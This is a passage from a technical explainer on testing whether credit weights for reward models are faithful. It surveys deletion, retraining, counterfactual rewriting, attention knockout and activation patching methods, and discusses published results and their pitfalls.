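A single pair proves little, so the tester should repeat the test on many pairs and average the difference between the weighted and random falls. If the difference averages −0.1 over 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. The weights might be slightly worse than random, but they can't be much better on average for pairs like these.

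### Results on classifiers and language models

Some real results closely resemble the invented ones. On a task where a classifier checks claims against a source text, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.037 for attention weights, 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME. Attention did better on film reviews, with 0.129 against 0.058 for random scores, but LIME was still higher at 0.187.

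On articles about medical trials, attention weights agreed far better than random scores with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet their comprehensiveness was −0.002, practically the same as the −0.001 for random scores. The weights were plausible but showed no sign of being faithful. However, the classifier was poor at the task, and DeYoung and colleagues observed that explanations of weak models tend to rank tokens badly.

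Huang and Chan ran a fairer version of the soft test on two modern language models with seven and eight billion parameters, adjusting all scores so that each method kept the same expected number of words. They took attention from the last layer, as Attention Based Credit does. Averaged over five datasets, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.768 in one model and 0.507 in the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. On sufficiency, attention beat random scores in both models, 0.493 to 0.427 and 0.461 to 0.365.

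Last-layer attention therefore contained some information about which words were enough for the answer, but did not help find all the words that contributed to it. Its advantage on sufficiency is also limited, because most methods beat random scores only at settings that kept more than half of the words. These models were choosing words rather than scoring responses, so the result gives reason to doubt attention weights in reward models but does not test them directly.

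### Masked text is unlike the training data

Reward models learn from complete responses. If a tester deletes a fifth of the words, the model has to score a kind of text that wasn't in its training data (out-of-distribution input). If the margin then falls, it's unclear how much of the fall comes from the missing content and how much from the text being unlike the training data.

Hase and colleagues make a more precise version of this argument. They point out that, for one trained model, the change in input must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. But suppose a classifier was trained on single words and a tester replaces the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask. Training did not determine that output, so it depends on accidents such as the network's random starting values. People expect an explanation to describe what the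 model learned from data, but this one partly describes the effects of those accidents.

When Hase and colleagues trained models on masked text as well as complete text, the comprehensiveness score that random search could reach on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points. Much of the original score apparently came from finding gaps that confused the model.

Comparing with random removals helps only if both kinds of removal damage the text to a similar degree. If the weights fall mostly on full stops, removing those tokens may leave the sentences readable, while random removals cut words from the middle of them. In the worked case, the margin of 1.6 after random removals could be low just because they damaged the text more. A tester can check this by drawing the random tokens from the same categories as the chosen ones, such as punctuation or nouns.

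### Length, redundancy and sign

Deleting tokens also shortens the response. This matters particularly for reward models, because *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length. Suppose the reward model in the worked case adds 0.01 to the score for every token, regardless of content. Deleting 40 tokens would then lower the margin by 0.4 through length alone, which is the entire fall seen when random tokens are deleted. Deleting the highest-weighted tokens lowered the margin by only 0.3, which would mean that their content was slightly lowering the score.

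Replacing the tokens with filler of the same length would remove this length effect. The three margins would become 2.1, 2.0 and 0.8, showing that only the leave-one-out tokens supported the preference. However, the filler can still be unlike the text the model was trained on. Running both deletion and replacement is useful because if deletion lowers the margin much more than filler does, the reward model may be rewarding length. A heat map can't show this because the effect is the same for every token.

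Redundant passages cause a different error. In the earlier example of a response with two apologies, weights that correctly mark one of them will score close to zero on comprehensiveness, although they may do well on sufficiency. Leave-one-out misses both apologies. Recomputing the leave-one-out effects after each removal helps, because the second apology becomes important once the first is removed. This takes 210 runs instead of 20 for a response with 20 phrases.

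Comprehensiveness can also hide effects with opposite signs. Deleting two tokens might lower the score by 0.3 because one had added 0.9 and the other had subtracted 0.6. Liu and colleagues found that attention weights scored about the same on comprehensiveness and sufficiency whether or not the top feature pushed the prediction in the direction its weight implied. Both measures average over so many features that an error about the most important one barely affects the result. Running their polarity test as well addresses this problem.

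### Scores that someone has optimised

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how easily a developer can inflate these measures. They added a detector that recognises whether an input is an ordinary text, a text without its highlighted words, or the highlighted words alone. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. The system reports zero confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words are removed, and full confidence when it receives only those words.

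The predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for explanations that highlighted random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick.

An ordinary reward model has no such detector, so this doesn't make every high score suspicious. But a high score is weak evidence if a developer trained the model to achieve it or chose the model from many candidates because of it. A model that reacts strongly to broken text could also get a high score by accident.

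### Retraining after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training new models on them. They called their method remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test example, then train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removals, the explanation has found useful parts of the input.

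Their experiments with images show how misleading it can be to test a model without retraining it. An image classifier was 76.7 percent accurate on complete pictures, but only 0.5 percent accurate when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced by an average colour. A new model, trained on pictures with the same amount missing, was 63.5 percent accurate. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from its never having been trained on pictures like these.

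They also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were informative, and tested a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in that order, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were removed.

Redundant words are a problem for ROAR, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly mark "great" as important, but a model retrained without that word can still learn the sentiment from "liked". Their recursive version removes a tenth of the tokens, trains a new model, computes new weights from it and uses those to choose the next tenth. "Liked" should get a high weight in the second round.

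Madsen and colleagues used this method to test attention in a recurrent network on eight datasets. Their score is 0 percent if removing the highest-weighted tokens lowers accuracy no more than removing random ones, and 100 percent if it immediately lowers accuracy as much as removing every token. Attention scored 78 percent on one set of artificial reasoning problems, 67 percent on patient records about diabetes and 37 percent on logical inference. On short film reviews it scored 16 percent, while a gradient-based method scored 38 percent. On records about anaemia it scored 8 percent, barely distinguishable from zero.

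Attention can be a good guide to the important words, and it sometimes beats methods that need more computation, but a result for one model and task doesn't carry over to others. Accuracy usually fell most steeply over the first 10 or 20 percent of tokens removed, which suggests that the rankings were better at the top than further down. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of their tests on a transformer because there is no single way to combine its many attention heads into one set of weights, and most reward models for text have the same problem.

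### Why retraining tests the data as much as the model

ROAR measures accuracy on a different model from the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the results as more of an indication of whether an explanation finds the dataset's key features.

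ROAR can fail weights that are faithful. In the earlier email example, suppose a reward model scores responses by whether they apologise, and its weights correctly mark the apologies. Suppose also that the preferred responses in the training data are longer. If a tester masks every apology and trains a new reward model, the new model can learn to prefer length and predict the human choices just as well. ROAR would find no drop in accuracy, so the faithful weights would fail the test. ROAR can also pass weights that are unfaithful. If the original model relies only on length but its weights happen to mark words that predict the human choices, removing those words may make every new model less accurate, and the weights would then pass.

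Retraining is a way to test whether any model could predict the preferences without certain words, but it is not a reliable way to find out what a particular reward model rewards.

The masks can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, so a new model trained on the masked reviews can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise in places for this reason. In preference data, the pattern of masks could similarly reveal which response people chose. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can only make an explanation look worse than it is. But Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, often improved the scores of image explanations by processing them in ways that couldn't add any information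 about the model. Blurrier explanations tended to score better, so a higher ROAR score doesn't prove that an explanation is more faithful.

This test takes a lot of compute. Testing one set of credit weights requires training 50 reward models if researchers remove five different fractions of the input, train five models for each fraction, and then repeat the process removing random parts for comparison.

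### Training the model to accept gaps

An approach that takes less computation is to train the reward model on masked text from the start, so that text with gaps resembles its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example, with the same label but most of the tokens missing. Accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models handled gaps much better.

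Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked half of the examples in each training batch, hiding between 0 and 100 percent of each one. They found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. They then used a statistical test on the models' internal states to check whether masked inputs were still unfamiliar to the models. Masked inputs were often unfamiliar after ordinary training but consistently passed the test after masked training.

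Unlike ROAR, this approach can test the model that people will use, one response at a time. Methods that mask tokens gave the most faithful explanations, and keeping the sign of each weight mattered a lot. On short film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 with signs and 16.6 without them, where the score is how much more accuracy fell than under random masking. The comparison favours signed rankings because masking by them can push the model towards the opposite answer, but an auditor studying a preference margin needs the information that the signs provide.

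The method has to be part of the reward model's training. Training a masked version of a deployed model produces a different model, which is also the drawback of ROAR. The experiments used RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in masked words. Most reward models are built from language models trained to predict the next word, and Madsen and colleagues expect that teaching those to accept masks would be harder.

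If people in the preference dataset tended to choose longer responses, masked training would directly teach the reward model to prefer length, because length is all it can learn from when a response is entirely masked. A developer could limit this by masking less of each response, or by leaving out heavily masked pairs that differ a lot in length, and should check the finished model for length bias.

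### A deletion test on reward models

The closest published example to such a test on reward models is by Xu and colleagues, who deleted different parts of the input and measured how much the reward changed. Their reward models estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so they learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions instead of human comparisons.

Deleting the question generally changed the reward least. Deleting half of the solution's steps changed it more, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. When a reward model was also used to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy averaged 66.5 percent over four sets of problems with the full input, 66.1 percent without the question and 65.5 percent without the first half of the steps. Accuracy was 64.4 percent without any selection, so the reward model kept most of its small benefit without the question.

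Xu and colleagues also kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones, and this changed the rewards more than deleting the whole question did. The model was clearly using the question when it had one, even though the small effect of deletion would suggest that a credit weight on the question should be close to zero. Deletion likely had little effect because a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so deleting the question only removes information that the solution already contains. Changing the numbers makes the question contradict the solution.

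## Testing by rewriting responses

A counterfactual rewrite changes the content of a response but leaves it a complete text, as Xu and colleagues did with questions when they replaced the numbers. A person or a language model writes a fluent new version that changes one quality and tries to keep everything else the same. The tester scores both versions with the reward model, and the difference in scores is the measured effect of that quality. If the other response in the pair stays the same, the preference margin changes by the same amount.

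Masking also shortens or damages a text, so it can't isolate most of the qualities that people care about. Correctness is even harder to isolate, because blanking out a date only makes an answer incomplete. A rewrite can make the answer wrong by changing the date. It can also make an email curt without shortening it, or lengthen a response without adding information.

Changing one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, usually changes others, such as its vocabulary and length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable and uses approximations from language models instead. A tester therefore has to find out how much the approximation distorts the result.

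### Rewriting twice

The obvious way to measure whether a reward model rewards a quality is to compare the average score of responses that have it with the average score of responses that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that this mixes the quality with everything that happens to accompany it. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos, the comparison measures typos as well as sentiment. They want to measure the average treatment effect instead:

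ATE = E[R(y(1)) − R(y(0))],

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response that differ only in whether they have the quality.

They use GPT-4o to write the missing version, with an instruction to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrects typos, however, so comparing an original with its rewrite still mixes two effects. Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, restoring the quality, and to compare the two rewritten versions. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that has the quality and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it, the estimate for a single response is

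R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the quality,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so both have corrected spelling. The average over all responses is the RATE estimate.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose a quality that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

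| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. The average effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. In the second review, GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and kept that change in the second, so it cancels too. Across the whole dataset, the estimates from the originals and from single rewrites fell further below zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

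Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative. The other is that the score is a sum,

R = f(quality, features that rewriting never changes) + g(features that rewriting may change).

The two rewrites' scores then differ by f with the quality minus f without it, plus a difference between two values of g that averages zero. The second assumption fails if, say, an apology adds 0.6 to the score of an untidy email but only 0.2 to a tidy one. Rewriting tidies both versions, so RATE would report 0.2 even if every original was untidy. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that real reward models meet them exactly.

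The correction changes the results for eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, which the paper prints with ArmoRM's scores for each version. When originals are compared with single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the average difference falls to 0.002, and the longer version scores lower in three cases. Short answers probably gained from tidying as well as from length. Some long answers scored lower after GPT-4o cut them and didn't recover when it lengthened them again, perhaps because they had lost useful detail. Whether that detail counts as part of "length" depends on how the tester defines the word.

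Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but on full datasets the double rewrites also gave much smaller effects than the simple comparison. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with correct answers of about 170 words and then with wordier versions of about 480. Length affected all five models, but an older one chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones chose it less often.

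*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to test four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. Overall, these models preferred the version with more list formatting in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 percent. People also compared 100 pairs for each quality, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on about 15 percent of the list pairs but on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness.

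### Changes that flip the preference

RATE gives an average over a dataset. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a single preference by looking for changes that would reverse it. If the model prefers A to B, a rewritten version A′ is a counterfactual if R(A′) < R(B), and a semifactual if it still scores at least as high as B. In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the preferred response, A, suggests revising bonding types and practising with a friend. A vaguer version scores lower than A but still above B, while a version that suggests copying from the friend scores below B.

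Jiang and colleagues use 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, clarity and verbosity. GPT-4o first lists the words in a response that are relevant to each attribute. It then rewrites the response once per attribute, focusing on those words, to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. They found counterfactuals for both responses in 69 percent of pairs in a dataset about harmlessness, 80 percent in one about helpfulness and 33 percent in HelpSteer2, which has longer responses. With two methods that don't target attributes, the figure was at most 26 percent.

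Finding more flips doesn't establish that the named attributes caused them, because the rewriting prompt also tells GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than its competitor overall. A rewrite for clarity could therefore change correctness too.

Jiang and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to each attribute by the preference flip rate, the share of pairs in which the rewrite reverses the model's preference. Like a change in probability, this rate depends on how close the two scores in each pair were before the rewrite, so a tester comparing attributes should also record the change in the margin.

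The flip rates still reflected a known difference between two reward models with the same architecture. Only one had been trained on the harmlessness dataset, and on that dataset it was most sensitive to harmlessness and three related attributes. The attribute rankings also depended on whether GPT-4o worsened the preferred response or improved the rejected one, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.49.

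The method can also suggest simpler tests. When asked to make a response less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such cases and counted how often five reward models preferred the rude version. Three smaller models preferred it in 75, 56 and 51 percent of cases, and two models with eight billion parameters did so in 30 and 15 percent. A two-word edit is much less likely than a full rewrite to change other things about the response, so these results are more convincing evidence about rudeness than the flip rates are.

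### Adding and removing a feature

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read two scored responses and describe, in its own words, features that may have earned the higher score. Another language model then checks each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions from GPT-4o, then learns to favour descriptions that passed both checks over those that didn't.

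He and colleagues tested it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each and three descriptions per pair. After the full training, 38 to 48 percent of descriptions passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's own descriptions passed 35 to 38 percent of the time, and attributes from the list Jiang and colleagues used passed 19 to 23 percent of the time. Training on the results of the checks clearly helped, but more than half of the best explainer's descriptions still failed at least one check.

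A pass is also fairly weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, adding a clarification raised the score by 5.56, while removing one lowered it by only 0.33. Some descriptions may pass by luck, since a quarter would pass both checks if edits moved scores up or down at random. The share could be higher for irrelevant edits, because almost any change may worsen an unusually good response or improve a bad one. Running the same checks with edits that leave the named feature unchanged would help estimate how often this happens.

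One of the published examples shows why it helps to read the rewrites. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and according to the description, the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. The lower-scoring response is muddled and partly suggests that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but the addition also gave it a clear, correct answer. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved the correct answer from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This fall of 1.31 is the better estimate of how much directness affects the score, because the answer stayed correct.

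### Comparing the effects with credit weights

These methods measure how much a quality matters, while token weights show which words get the credit. To compare the two, a tester has to mark the words that carry each quality and add up their weights. The tester should mark the words before anyone looks at the weights. Both Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues already have language models pick out such words, but they use the words to guide the edits. He and colleagues limit the selection to five short phrases copied exactly from the response, which keeps the marked spans small.

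Suppose a reward model prefers one of two responses about removing a wine stain. The tester rewrites the preferred response to remove each quality in turn and records how far the margin falls.

| Quality | Share of tokens | Summed credit weight | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly opening and closing | 10% | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Explanation of why the method works | 50% | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Correct cleaning product | 15% | 0.15 | 0.6 |
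| Warning about bleach | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The friendly phrases rank first by weight but third by measured effect. The rank correlation between weights and effects is 0.4. Ranking the qualities by their share of the tokens gives a correlation of 1 with the effects, so in this case the weights are less informative than the length of the spans.

With four qualities, the correlation for a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.58, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance. Averaging over 200 independent pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04. The tester should compare the average for the credit weights with the averages for span length and for shuffled weights. If the credit weights don't do better than span length, they add nothing to the ranking of these qualities.

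Noise in the measured effects also limits their correlation with the weights. The side effects of RATE's rewrites cancel on average, but not necessarily for a single response, so each pair needs several independent rewrites. If the effects measured from two sets of rewrites of the same responses correlate at only 0.5, even perfect weights would correlate at only about 0.7 with either set.

The two columns must also measure comparable things. The tester should compare attention weights with the size of each effect, ignoring its sign, but can compare signed credits, such as Shapley values, with the signed effects. Even exact Shapley values may differ in size from the rewrite effects, because they are computed by replacing a phrase with blank space, while a rewrite replaces the correct cleaning product with a wrong one. With double rewrites, the tester should take the weights from the rewritten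 version that has the quality, since that is the text whose score the tester measured. If the original's weights are very different, the result doesn't apply to them.

### Qualities without a location

The comparison fails when the feature being tested is missing from the response. If a response about mixing cleaning products leaves out a safety warning, adding one might raise the score by 1.5, but the original has no words to mark, so the summed weight is zero whatever the individual weights are. The instructions from He and colleagues allow for this by letting the list of phrases be empty when a feature is missing. The tester can add the warning and check its weights, but those weights describe a different response.

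Overall tone causes the opposite problem. If a response is formal throughout, the marked span covers every token, so the weights add up to one, again regardless of how they are distributed. Length, coherence and relevance to the question cause a similar problem. A tester should list these qualities separately, with their measured effects, because leaving them out would make the token weights look like a more complete explanation than they are.

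Testing weights on named qualities doesn't require locating those qualities in the response. With ArmoRM, a tester can make a response more formal, then apply the earlier formula for the difference between two responses to the original and the rewrite. This shows which heads account for the change in the score, even if none of them has "formality" in its name.

### What else a rewrite changes

Even a small edit changes several things at once. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Most of the changes after the gender swaps may therefore reflect sensitivity to any rewording, though without the paraphrases for comparison they would have looked like evidence of bias.

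One proposed test compares each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 such tests showed a significant effect of gender or writing style. The same approach did detect gender bias in a task where a model guesses people's occupations from biographies, so it isn't too strict to find real effects.

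For a reward model, the tester can compare the average size of the margin change after each kind of edit. If it is 0.5 for politeness rewrites and 0.4 for paraphrases, most of the change isn't specific to politeness. But if paraphrases raise and lower the margin equally often while politeness rewrites nearly always lower it, that is evidence of a real effect even if the sizes are similar.

Double rewriting doesn't remove a side effect that always accompanies a change in the quality being tested. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made a response more negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. The negative version made false claims, and these may have caused the drop rather than the negative sentiment. Other responses have no sentiment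 to reverse. For example, rewriting turned a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples and leaving out datasets where the quality isn't well defined.

The rewriting model also adds its own style to the text. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically favour or penalise text that resembles the writing of particular language models. If an original response is compared with a rewrite, this bias can look like an effect of the chosen quality. Comparing two rewrites gives both versions the same style, but the result may apply only to text written that way. Repeating the test with a rewriting model from another developer helps to reveal this problem. For some qualities, adding a fixed phrase instead of rewriting the response avoids the problem. When Fein and colleagues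 put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

### Effects that cancel in the average

An average effect of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. If courtesy adds 0.8 to the score for complaint letters and subtracts 0.8 for programming questions, a dataset with equal numbers of both gives an average of zero. A large credit weight on the courteous phrases in one complaint letter could still be faithful despite that average. The tester should therefore choose groups of prompts in advance and report the effect for each group.

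Reber and colleagues also separated responses that originally had the quality from those that didn't, and found that the two averages can differ substantially. For example, helpful responses may lose a lot of reward when rewritten to be unhelpful, while unhelpful ones gain little from being made helpful. The average for all responses then depends on how many of each kind the dataset contains.

Some of the variation in measured effects between prompts will be noise from the rewriting, which the tester can measure by rewriting each response several times. If the effects have a variance of 0.50 across prompts and 0.45 across repeated rewrites of the same response, real differences between prompts account for only about 0.05. Large negative effects on a few prompts would then not be good evidence that the reward model treats those prompts differently.

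## Testing by ablating parts inside the reward model

Deleting or rewriting part of a response shows whether its content affects the score, but not how the reward model uses that content to compute the score. A tester can investigate this by keeping the text fixed and ablating parts of the network, which means switching them off or replacing their output. This is especially useful for testing weights that come from inside the network, such as those of Attention Based Credit, which are taken from the reward model's last attention layer.

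Those weights can miss a decisive phrase because earlier layers have already copied its content into later positions. In the earlier film review, for example, much of the credit fell on a full stop.

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) tested how much language models depend on attention in their upper layers by skipping it. On three of four datasets, performance sometimes held up surprisingly well, but on mathematics exercises it fell to chance. A tester can skip a reward model's last attention step in the same way and recompute the preference margin. If the margin barely changes, the weights in that layer can't explain much of the preference.

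### Blocking attention to part of a response

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more selective method called attention knockout. The method stops one position from attending to another by adding minus infinity to the attention score for that pair before the softmax. The weight for that pair becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one.

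In a reward model, the natural position to block is the final one, where the model computes the score. In an invented example, a model scores a response with an apology 1.5 points higher than one without, and a tester tries three knockouts.

| Attention blocked | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Final position to the apology, last layer only | 1.5 |
| Final position to the apology, all layers | 1.3 |
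| All later positions to the apology, all layers | 0.7 |

Blocking the final position's attention to the apology in the last layer doesn't change the margin, so a large last-layer weight on the apology would be misleading. The apology could still matter, because the final position could have attended to it in an earlier layer. Blocking that attention in every layer lowers the margin by 0.2. The words after the apology can still attend to it and pass the information on. Blocking their attention to it too lowers the margin by another 0.6, which suggests that most of the apology's influence took this indirect route. This last knockout is similar to deleting the apology, except that the other tokens keep their positions.

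Real models can behave like this. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied trigger words that make a language model switch languages. Blocking access to the triggers from the first layer onwards removed their effect, but blocking it only in late layers did not, because the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

Late attention matters in other cases. Geva and colleagues gave two language models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in five or nine neighbouring layers at a time. When these were middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking several layers is often more informative than blocking one, since a model may be able to read the same information one layer earlier or later.

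Knockouts could also change the score by increasing the remaining attention weights. If the apology had 60 percent of the attention in some layer, blocking it multiplies every other weight there by 2.5. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore adds controls that block other connections in the same layers. For a reward model, a good control is another phrase of the same length that receives a similar amount of attention.

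### Splitting the score into layer contributions

Knockouts follow the path from a piece of text to the score. Another approach starts at the score and works backwards. Each transformer layer has an attention part and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the position's vector, so the vector at the final position is a sum:

h = e + Σ_l (a_l + m_l),

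where e is the final token's initial vector, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer l. The reward head turns h into a score by taking its dot product with a fixed vector w, the reward direction, and adding a constant b. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products,

R = w · h + b = w · e + Σ_l (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b.

Each term w · a_l or w · m_l is that component's contribution to the score. The component's contribution to the margin is the difference between the term's values for the two responses, and b cancels.

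Most models rescale h just before the reward head, in a step called the final norm. This step divides h by a number s that measures its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the split remains exact for a given text if we multiply each entry of w by its learned factor and divide every contribution by the s the model used for that text. If an ablation changes s, the split no longer predicts the result exactly.

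A contribution measures only what a component writes directly along the reward direction at the final position. An early layer may have a contribution of zero even if it detects an apology and a later layer carries its output to the final position.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a component by replacing its output. The tester runs the model on the preferred response A and the other response B, saves the internal values, and then runs it again with one change. There are three common forms:

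- **Noising** runs the model on A but gives one component its output from B. If the score falls, the component was necessary for A's high score under these conditions.
- **Denoising** runs the model on B but gives one component its output from A. If the score rises to A's level, that component is sufficient to restore it.
- **Zeroing** runs the model on A and sets one component's output to zero. It doesn't need a second response, but it can produce internal states that the model would never reach.

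Noising and denoising can give opposite answers. Suppose two components detect politeness, and the score rises by 1 if either does. Noising one component changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the full point. If the score instead rises only when both detect politeness, noising either component removes the point, and denoising only one does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". Noising finds every component of the circuit, while denoising finds only the neuron where the two signals meet.

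It is therefore worth running both, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also recommends. The paper warns against calling a component "the mechanism" for a behaviour just because changing it changes the output.

### Contributions and patching in two reward models

Nadaf used the reward-lens software to run both analyses on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single reward direction. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP, so there are 64 components to compare.

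Nadaf measured the contributions on about 695 pairs of responses per model. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96 percent of pairs, for both models and for each of the three qualities reported: helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf also applied the reward direction to the vector at each layer to see when the difference between the responses appeared. In Skywork, the difference reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, at 64 to 78 percent on average, and the point varied more between pairs.

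In Skywork, the lists of top contributors were nearly the same for every quality, so the fact that a late MLP contributed most is little evidence of which quality decided the preference.

Nadaf then noised all 64 components and compared the size of each component's effect with the size of its contribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the components in the same order.

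| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but their patching effects were close to zero. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09).

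### Why the rankings may disagree

Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because Nadaf patched only the first pair for each quality, and the paper acknowledges that the individual figures describe those examples. The 64 components in a correlation are not 64 independent tests, so even a very small p-value is little evidence about other pairs. The ArmoRM figures also use the average of the model's 19 directions instead of the gate's mixture for each prompt.

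A more serious problem is that the two measurements cover different positions. The contributions come from the final token only, but the patches replace a component's output across the sequence. Only one attention step comes before the first MLP, so its outputs still mostly describe individual words. Replacing them all with outputs from the other response comes close to swapping the text itself, which should change the score a lot.

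The swap isn't clean, though, because the initial vectors still come from the original response, so the model processes a mixture of two texts. This may help explain why the effect, 30.31, was so much larger than the average margin for helpfulness pairs, 6.4.

The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are even harder to interpret. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. That can't be true of the last MLP, because only the final norm and the reward head come after it. If a patch replaced its output at the final token, the score would change by the difference between the contributions of the original and replacement outputs, apart from any change in the norm.

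A simpler explanation is how the software handles length. When two responses differ in length, it patches only the positions they share, counting from the beginning. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original value, so patching the last MLP has no effect, however much that MLP contributes. If the preferred response is shorter, its final token receives a value from the middle of the other response.

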